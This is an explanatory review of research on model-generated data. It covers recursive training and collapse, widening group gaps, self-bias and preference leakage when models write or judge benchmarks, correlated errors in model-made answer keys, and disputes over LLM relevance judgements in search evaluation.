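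Results were similar for a model that generates molecular structures. For a model that generates faces, the error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

For a linear model, the error after $n$ rounds is

$$\text{replacing: } c\,n,\qquad \text{accumulating: } c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{i^2}\le 1.64\,c$$

where $c$ depends on the noise, the number of features and the amount of data per round. With accumulation, round $i$ contributes only $1/i$ of the dataset at that point, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

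This result assumes that the noise in each round is independent and averages zero, which makes it a result about random errors. If every model instead drifts by $d$ in the same direction, the contributions add up to

$$d\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n\right)$$

and this sum has no upper limit. With a drift of 2 points and no new human captions, the tenth model would be off by 5.9 points instead of 20, and the hundredth by 10.4. Accumulation thus stops random errors from building up but only slows a systematic one, because the original data becomes an ever smaller part of the whole.

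*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which each model trains on the original data plus only the newest model's output. If the two parts are equal in size, $h$ stays at 50% and the same drift would settle at 4 points. Discarding old synthetic data can therefore be better than keeping everything when the error is systematic.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that grows without limit, but Shumailov and colleagues would count the loss of glasses from generated faces as early collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also always generated data with some randomness, and left open what happens when a model gives only its top answer.

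### Gaps between groups

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (*Fairness Feedback Loops*, 2024) trained chains of image classifiers, each on labels produced by the one before it. After 40 rounds, accuracy at classifying coloured digits had fallen by 10 to 15%. On one of the two digit datasets, the differences in treatment between colour groups had grown by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy at telling men's faces from women's fell to chance within ten rounds, but this result means little because accuracy started at only 57%.

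In another experiment, the images also came from a chain of generators, and one sex eventually disappeared from the generated celebrity portraits. The decline was considerably slower when half the training data consisted of real images. Wyllie and colleagues describe their set-up as a worst case because all the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding models. They also found that the decline is easy to miss, because each classifier appeared nearly 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair when they scored it against its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones.

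In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. In some runs the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography, and in others it wrote the whole text after seeing three examples. Each new round started from either the latest model or a fresh copy of an earlier one.

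After each round, the model chose between two professions for real biographies. For each profession, the researchers subtracted the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. They then took the root mean square of these differences as the overall gap, in points.

| Training text | Model trained in each round | Gap at start | Largest gap | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
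| Continued biographies | Latest | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Whole biographies | Latest | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Continued biographies | Fresh copy | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies | Fresh copy | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human biographies only | Latest | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |

The gap was above its starting value in all 20 rounds with generated text and in none of the four further rounds with human text. This is good evidence that the generated text widened the gap, even though people had written almost half of each continued biography. In the first setting, the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses at the start and 43 points less often at the end. However, figures for single professions are noisy. In the third setting, the gap for nurses was 49 points in one round and 12 in the next.

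Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the first setting, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 42.1 to 33.8 after four rounds, but it also fell to 34.6 after four further rounds on human biographies. Most of the loss apparently came from repeated training on biographies, regardless of who wrote them. In the second setting, the gap returned almost to its starting value while accuracy at choosing professions fell from 80% to 72%, so the model may have looked fairer partly because it had become worse overall.

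### A captioner in a loop

In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) had the captioning model BLIP-2 describe 1,000 COCO photographs, trained it on its own captions, and repeated this for ten rounds. They did the same with the image generator Stable Diffusion, training it on pictures it made from existing captions.

The captions didn't become more uniform. BLIP-2 used a larger vocabulary than it did after training on human captions, but its sentences became less grammatical. CLIP's score for how well the captions matched their pictures rose until the third round, then slowly fell.

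The researchers also connected the two models. In one arrangement, a frozen model (one given no further training) wrote a new caption for each generated picture, or drew a new picture for each generated caption. In another, both models trained on the synthetic pairs. The table shows the results after ten rounds. BLEU measures how much the word sequences in generated captions overlap with those in human captions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

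| Arrangement | Captioner's BLEU (higher is better) | Image generator's FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | 0.017 | 253 |
| Other model frozen | 0.032 | 223 |
| Both models trained | 0.009 | 313 |

Hu and colleagues recommend keeping at least one frozen model in the loop. The results for the image generator support this better than those for the captioner, whose first two scores have margins of 0.012 and 0.018. BLEU is also a poor measure of accuracy, since an accurate caption can use different words from a human-written one. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether hallucinations accumulated.

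A frozen labeller can also become outdated. In the digit experiments by Wyllie and colleagues, the generated images gradually deteriorated until the original labeller could no longer classify them reliably. As a result, classifiers that learned from it ended up 10 to 20 points less accurate than those that learned from their predecessors. The classifiers that learned from their predecessors were less fair, however.

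Stable Diffusion's pictures also acquired a gender bias that wasn't in the captions. After ten rounds, it drew women more often than before for most of ten occupations, including some where women were already the large majority. Its colours also became more saturated in every round. When Hu and colleagues reduced the saturation after each round, most of the shift towards women disappeared. The rising saturation, a technical fault with no obvious social meaning, had evidently caused much of the shift.

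### How closely do real pipelines resemble these loops?

Real captioning pipelines usually have an advantage over these loops, because the photographs are real and only the text comes from a model. Caption errors can't degrade the pictures, and correct captions of similar pictures may contradict the wrong ones.

It is less clear whether the data accumulates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point to Meta's Llama models, whose training sets grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens over three versions. That is a good argument that web text accumulates. But developers who recaption a collection often replace most of the old captions, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3, so captions may not accumulate even when the images do.

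Whisper is closer to a loop, since large-v2 transcribed four fifths of the audio used to train large-v3. Suppose the rest counts as human-labelled, OpenAI used the same mixture for every version, and each round added the same amount of drift. The total would then level off at five times the drift from one round. Yet large-v3 made fewer errors than large-v2. Most of these experiments used the same kind of model in every round, but real successors often have better designs and more data, so their drift may shrink.

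Developers also combine labels from more than one model. Hu and colleagues found that adding captions from a second, frozen model raised BLIP-2's final BLEU score from 0.017 to 0.071. Combining models should help most with errors that the models don't share.

Many real pipelines try to remove false statements from the generated data before the next round, but none of these experiments did. In the recursion, a good filter lowers $d$. But a filter that shares the labeller's bias will let the biased captions through, and one that scores typical captions higher could remove the rare ones even faster.

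Real model families have also gone through far fewer rounds than the 40 or 90 in some of these experiments, so the drift in a single round matters more for them than the long-run limit. Developers can measure that drift by having people label a sample of new photographs, then checking whether the model departs further from those labels than its training captions did.

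## Does a benchmark written by a model favour that model?

Models often score higher on tests they wrote or marked themselves, but the advantage varies widely, and several recent checks found none.

A model can influence test results in three roles:

- As a test writer, it produces the questions and often the answers. Its test has self-bias if the model does better on it, compared with other models, than on a similar test written by people.
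- As a judge, it rates answers or picks the better of two. It has self-bias if it favours its own answers more than their quality justifies.
- As a labeller, it writes training data for a student. If the same model or a related one later judges that student, it may favour answers that resemble its own. Researchers call this preference leakage.

### Seven models take each other's tests

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured self-bias in test writers. Because some tests are harder than others, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

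$$R(M\mid\text{test})=\frac{\text{score of }M}{\text{average score of the reference models}}$$

$$\text{self-bias}(M)=R(M\mid\text{test by }M)-R(M\mid\text{test by people})$$

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the group averages 60%, and 70% on a human-written test, where the group also averages 70%. The model scores 1.1 times the group average on its own test and 1.0 times the average on the human-written test, so its self-bias is 0.1, even though its raw score is lower on its own test.

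Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a mathematics test and a language understanding test, then took all the tests. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. To find the source of the bias, Yuan and colleagues had each model supply only one part of a test. Ideally, people would have supplied the rest, but OpenAI's o3-mini did so where that was impractical.

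| What the model supplied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Most of the advantage came from the answers, because a model that makes a mistake in the answer key tends to make it again when it takes the test. The three parts of the advantage add up to more than the total, so they must overlap. The study reports that wrong answers contribute 67% of the bias in mathematics, but this is their share of the sum of the parts, not of the total.

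Yuan and colleagues also prove that, on average, models agree with their own answers at least as often as with those of a model picked at random from the group. If model $i$ gives answer $y$ with probability $p_i(y)$, the difference for $T$ models is

$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{y}\bigl(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\bigr)^2$$

which can't be negative. For example, one model answers "12" 90% of the time and "15" otherwise, while another answers "12" only 30% of the time. They match their own earlier answers 70% of the time on average, but each other's only 34% of the time. This holds only for the average. A model that wavers between two answers can agree with a more consistent model more often than with itself.

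Some models, such as DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, did relatively worse on most model-written benchmarks than on the human-written one. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning that the human-written questions were probably in these models' training data. A statistical test for contamination flagged the same models, but it isn't independent confirmation because it also compares scores on human-written and model-written questions. Contamination would also make the other models' self-bias look larger, because they would look worse on the human-written benchmark next to models with inflated scores.

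To reduce self-bias, the researchers had the models pool their lists of topics, paraphrase each other's questions and reconsider their answers after seeing the other models' answers. They then combined the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agreed with the overall result.

| Mathematics test | Average self-bias | Correlation with scores on the human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own test | 0.121 | 0.79 |
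| After pooling, paraphrasing and reconsidering answers | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| After also mixing the tests equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| After mixing them with weights | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Mixing had by far the largest effect on self-bias, but part of that effect follows from how self-bias is calculated. When all models take the same test, one model can gain relative to the group only if others lose. If the reference group consisted only of the test writers, their average self-bias would be zero. The mixed test's higher correlation with the human-written test is better evidence that it is more accurate.

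### Writing the test and marking it

A translation has no single correct answer, so someone has to judge it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, used translation to separate the effects of writing a test and judging the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages, including Bemba and Aymara, for which models have relatively little training text. All three translated every text into English. The researchers ranked the translations and calculated

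$$\text{bias}(M)=\text{rank of }M\text{ according to }M-\text{average rank of }M\text{ according to its rivals}$$

A lower rank is better, so a negative bias means that a model favours itself. These are the average ranks when each model wrote the texts and also judged the translations:

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
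| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own benchmark. Claude came last on both of the others, which gives it a bias of −0.55.

The exact figures depend on treating the rivals' rankings as correct, although the rivals favour themselves too. If Gemini's benchmark ranked Gemini accurately while the other two ranked their own models too high, those two would push Gemini down, and its accurate ranking would count as self-bias. Still, the three benchmarks disagree about which translator is best, so they can't all be right.

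Xu and colleagues also tested each role separately. They isolated test writing by having an independent program rate the translations, and judging by having the models rate translations of texts written by people.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

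They conclude that the two biases compound. For all three models, the combined bias is larger than the bias from writing the test, but it is larger than the bias from judging only for Claude. The texts differed between conditions, so this comparison is rough, but judging seems to have contributed more than writing.

Repetitive writing may be part of the explanation. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even when they were about different topics. In 22% of Gemini's texts, the same phrase repeats over and over. One Aymara text repeats the word "lurawinak" dozens of times, and Gemini's own translation turns it into a normal sentence about mobile phones. Xu and colleagues suggest that each model handles the faults in its own texts better than other models do. The evidence is thin, because the percentages they report imply that the repetition survived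 in 77 of Gemini's 89 translations of such texts, compared with 81 of GPT-4.1's and 84 of Claude's. Claude's texts had no such repetition, yet Claude had the largest combined bias.

Using more varied texts reduced the bias somewhat. For each model, the researchers compared the 50 texts that least resembled its others with 50 random ones. With the independent program as judge, the bias shrank from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.24 to about −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude. When the models also acted as judges, only Gemini's bias fell noticeably, so varying the texts does little to correct a judge's bias.

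Self-bias was much weaker when the models translated from English, which they all write well. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with prompts like those on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. Gemini's bias was −0.02 for English prompts and −0.39 for Bemba ones. But GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba, so weak language skills can't explain all self-bias. Self-bias also mattered less when the ranked models differed clearly in quality. All three benchmarks ranked three weaker open models in the same order.

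### When the judge taught the student

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model judges student models trained on data labelled by the judge itself or by a related model. They distinguish three cases: the labeller and the judge are the same model, one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or both belong to the same family, like different versions of GPT.

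In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate student on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge pairs of students on two sets of chat questions. Let $W(i,j)$ be the share of comparisons that model $i$'s student wins when model $j$ is the judge. The preference leakage score for two models is

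$$\frac12\left(\frac{W(i,i)-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

where $\bar W_i$ is the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$, and $\bar W_j$ is the average of $W(j,j)$ and $W(j,i)$. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

| Models that taught and judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
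| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The formula compares two judges' verdicts on the same answers, so a real difference in quality between the students doesn't by itself produce a high score. But a score near zero doesn't prove that the judges are fair, because GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences and could both overrate the same student.

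The effect was weaker when the judge and labeller were less closely related. For Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when the labeller and judge were the same model and about 20% when the labeller had learned from the judge. It fell to 8.9% for closely related models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and to 2.8% for more distantly related ones, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The effect grew with the share of the labeller's answers in the training data, and there was no safe threshold.

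Preference leakage is hard to detect because developers rarely disclose which models wrote their training data, and judges don't appear to recognise their students' answers. When Li and colleagues tested this, the judges were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small BERT classifier trained on examples correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain recognisable traces. These traces were partly stylistic, since having another model neutralise the style of the answers in a repeat of the experiment lowered the preference leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

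### Is a model biased or just better?

A judge that prefers its own answers 70% of the time isn't biased if they really are better 70% of the time. One way to check is to use questions with verifiable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) did this and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, mostly because those answers were correct more often. But when stronger models were wrong, they were also more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answers.

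Even that may not be self-bias. A judge that can't solve a problem may fail to recognise a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore repeated four earlier studies with an extra control:

$$\text{excess}=P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer})-P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer})$$

On one mathematics test, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers 33% of the time and other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Qwen2.5 72B picked its own 54% of the time, 20 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers, but this result is based on only 20 problems. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant, so some self-bias is real, but earlier studies greatly overestimated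 it.

For open-ended questions, researchers can keep the answers the same and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models, none of which judged text it had written itself. For each family $f$, they calculated

$$\text{lift}(f)=\text{support for }f\text{ from judge }f-\text{average support for }f\text{ from the other judges}$$

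All four families had a positive lift, meaning that each family's own judge supported its answers more than the other judges did. The lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's lift was also 7.6 points, with 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families is misleading, because the result also depends on how popular the family's answers are with every judge. By that measure, Qwen, whose answers were popular with every judge, had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none.

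Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families. Accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%. Judges may therefore favour familiar text, though this is only a correlation.

### Checking newer judges against human votes

In Han and Kim (2026), *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, five recent models judged 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers that people had already voted on. The table shows how many more or fewer points each judge gave a company's models than the human voters did.

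| Judge | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own company's models relative to those of all other companies, including two not shown here. Haiku did the opposite, and Luna showed no clear preference. But Haiku, an Anthropic model, favoured Google's models almost as much as Google's own Flash-Lite did, so most of Flash-Lite's apparent bias towards its own company may be a general preference for that kind of answer. The human votes are also an imperfect standard, since they record which answer one person liked, not which was correct.

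Han and Kim also describe a September 2026 analysis by the Arena team, in which most of twelve judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models.

### Swapping the test writer

Researchers can also check for this bias by having another model write the test and seeing whether the ranking changes. The results are mixed. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 models by how well they judge conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer of the conversations, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other models' ranks hardly changed. In *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026), a model's score fell by 0.03 to 0.05 when reference answers written by its own family were replaced, and changed by less than 0.01 when another family's answers were replaced.

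Other benchmarks passed the same kind of check. For *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), the model Kimi 2.5 Thinking wrote patient records from structured medical data. When GPT 5.3 rewrote some of them, the ranking of four models, including Kimi, stayed essentially the same. The correct answers came from the underlying data, not Kimi, which removes what Yuan and colleagues found to be the main source of self-bias. *DevBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, compared tests written by three models and found no significant advantage for models from the test writer's family. *EpiQAL* (2026) found that the ranking of 13 models was largely unchanged when a different model family wrote its epidemiology questions, though each part of this check used only 50 articles.

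Averages can hide large differences between models. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, models scored on average only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own family. But GPT-5.4-mini scored 28 points higher on such tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19 points lower. Some of these gaps may arise because one family's tasks were easier or harder for all models.

In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.95 and 0.88 for finding relevant information in test data written by two other GPT models, but only 0.56 on data written by Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison tested no other model, so Claude's data may simply have been harder.

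*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a null result for preference leakage. Researchers trained two small models as dental hygiene coaches, partly on text by Claude, and checked whether a Claude judge favoured them more, relative to a GPT judge, as the training set grew. The Claude judge's relative preference rose in three of 14 comparisons, fell in six and showed no clear change in five. However, the smallest training set had 1,000 examples, so the check would have missed any favouritism those examples had already produced.

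## How do wrong model-made labels distort scores and research findings?

When a model writes the answer key for a test, its mistakes can lower some tested models' scores and raise others. In research, similar errors can make two similar groups of texts look different, or hide a real difference.

### How a wrong key can reverse a ranking

Let $e$ be the fraction of questions with a wrong key, $a$ a model's accuracy on the other questions, and $r$ the rate at which it gives the key's wrong answer. The model earns points in both ways, so

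$$\text{measured score}=(1-e)\,a+e\,r$$

The formula for its true accuracy is the same, except that its accuracy on the questions with a wrong answer key replaces $r$. The table shows an invented example with $e=10\%$.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the key is right | 90% | 86% |
| Repeats the error where the key is wrong | 5% | 70% |
| Accuracy where the key is wrong | 90% | 20% |
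| True accuracy | 90.0% | 79.4% |
| Measured score | 81.5% | 84.4% |

Model A is more than ten points better, but it scores about three points lower. A model that never made a mistake would score 90% on this test, and one that copied the labeller perfectly would score 100%.

The gap between two measured scores is

$$(1-e)(a_A-a_B)+e\,(r_A-r_B)$$

With these figures, B overtakes A once more than 5.8% of the key is wrong. If both models repeated the key's errors equally often, the second term would be zero and A would stay ahead. Random errors in a key therefore tend to lower all scores and narrow the gaps between models without changing their ranking much. Systematic errors do more damage because some models share them and others don't, which is also how a wrong key produces self-bias.

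Land and Bikel (2026) measured something close to $r$ in published benchmarks in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and identified questions whose answer key is probably wrong. Older automatic judges had caused some of these errors, and developers had copied others unchanged from earlier benchmarks. In one such question, about business etiquette in Japan, the preferred answer states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

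On benchmarks that ask which of several answers is better, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with suspected errors in the answer key 78% of the time, while other reward models did so 38% of the time. If 5% of an answer key were wrong, that difference would raise its score by two percentage points relative to the others. Land and Bikel suggest that the model was either trained on data that overlapped with the tests or adapted too closely to them, but they can't tell which.

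### Do models make the same mistakes?

Different models give the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random picks would match 33% of the time. In a collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

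In both collections, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly known connection.

Random picking is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The answer keys may also contain errors. If two models both give the right answer to a question whose key is wrong, the comparison counts this as a shared mistake. This will happen most often with accurate models, so faults in the tests could explain some of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes.

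*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found the same ambiguity in the results of three models on MMStar, a test of image understanding. When two of the models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64 to 74% of cases, compared with 26 to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. On 8.9% of the questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, but the answer key gave a different one. The key may be wrong on these questions, or the models may share a mistake, and only a human check can settle which.

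*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which linked a student's gains to its differences from the labeller, also measured how alike models are after allowing for their accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would. Two independent models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 80% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.42. Among 130 models, the more capable ones were more alike, even when they came from different developers.

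This similarity was also linked to higher grades. Nine judge models marked written answers by 39 models without an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 71% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter version and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen model was right on 41% of multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama on 51%. For every judge, similarity still predicted higher marks after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This is a correlation, and testing the cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

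### Do several labellers make a better key?

Developers might hope to remove shared mistakes by having several models vote on each answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The standard was the majority answer of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth

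$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one such case would be expected if the judges were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On a second dataset, the vote did worse than the best judge, at 77.7% against 84.2%. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, it matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time.

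Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, so the error rates are probably higher than on ordinary test questions. Some of the "errors" may also be defensible readings. But the main result also held when the task was to judge which of two chatbot answers is better.

Choosing a second labeller from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false statement. If they accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the shared rate is

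$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 10% of false statements, both will accept the same 1% of false statements if their errors are independent, and 4.2% if the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this shared rate to 3.3%. Halving both models' error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%, so using more accurate models can reduce shared errors more than using more varied ones.

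Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing open models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the shared rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods used small classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, so the figures for written answers may differ.

### When one model's answers are the whole key

Kim and colleagues also scored models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones. Using each labeller's answers inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the labeller's own company. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, which got no credit for answering correctly where the labeller was wrong.

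In an extreme case, the ranking turns upside down. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider questions with two options and tested models that are right wherever the labeller is. Then $a=1$, and a model that doesn't repeat the labeller's error must have given the right answer. If it answers a fraction $c$ of the wrongly keyed questions correctly,

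$$\text{measured score}=1-e\,c$$

so every additional right answer lowers its score. With a labeller that is 80% accurate, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 90%, one with 95% scores 85%, and a perfect one scores 80%.

Real models don't fit this pattern exactly. Dorner and colleagues scored ten leading models against answers from Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the knowledge test MMLU. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

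A judge model that usually agrees with people can still distort scores. If it matches human verdicts 85% of the time, a model's measured score can be up to 15 points too high or too low. Two models' true scores would then have to differ by more than 30 points to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly. To guarantee the correct ranking of models two points apart, the judge would have to agree with people more than 99% of the time. Errors usually cancel out enough to keep the distortion below these limits, but you can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether they have.

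### The dispute over search results

To compare search engines, researchers use relevance judgements, which record whether a document answers a query. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations by the US standards institute NIST, has traditionally employed people to make these judgements. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open tool, based on a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing, that has a language model judge relevance instead.

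Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested the tool on 77 entries from 19 teams at TREC 2024. The tool's judgements ranked the entries much as people's did on three measures, including nDCG@20, which covers the first 20 results and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. People were stricter than the model, but leniency doesn't change the order if it raises every entry's score equally. The study concludes that the tool can replace people for comparing systems.

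A direct reply, *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), argues that this conclusion doesn't withstand scrutiny. It points out that the analysis was preliminary and that others had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar evidence nearly two years earlier. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) also opposes the practice.

One of the main objections is circularity, which *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised early on. If a search engine used the judging model to order its results, its $r$ would be close to 100%, so it would get an excellent score whether or not people found the results useful. *Perspectives* considers the defence that the judging model may be too expensive to run as a search engine. But a developer could avoid most of the cost by using it only to reorder the first few results.

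The two sides partly disagree about what a high correlation proves. Much of the correlation across 77 entries can come from the easy task of separating good systems from poor ones. It is weaker evidence that the judge can rank two close leaders, and no evidence that it can correctly rate a future system tuned to score well with it.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that the correlations in the TREC study were lower when the researchers compared systems on individual topics. On Portuguese collections, model judgements reproduced the human rankings for nDCG but not for precision or recall in the first ten results. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites research in which models distinguished degrees of relevance less finely than people did. Model judgements therefore seem adequate for rough comparisons over many queries, but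 evaluating a system that contains the judge or a closely related model requires human judgements.

### False findings in social science

Social scientists often use labels to test whether two groups of texts differ. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined how often model labels lead to the wrong conclusion. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting 13 million labels. A hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and with model labels, and treated the human result as correct.

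LLM hacking means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, even by accident. In the table, the first column of figures shows shares of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference. The other two columns show shares of the hypotheses for which human labels did show a significant difference.

| Labeller | Found a false difference | Missed a difference | Found the opposite difference |
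|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27% | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% |

At the 5% significance level used, the tests should show a difference in only about 5% of cases where none exists. Random labels came close to that rate, because errors unrelated to the groups obscure real differences but rarely create false ones. The models' much higher rates suggest that their errors often depended on which group a text belonged to.

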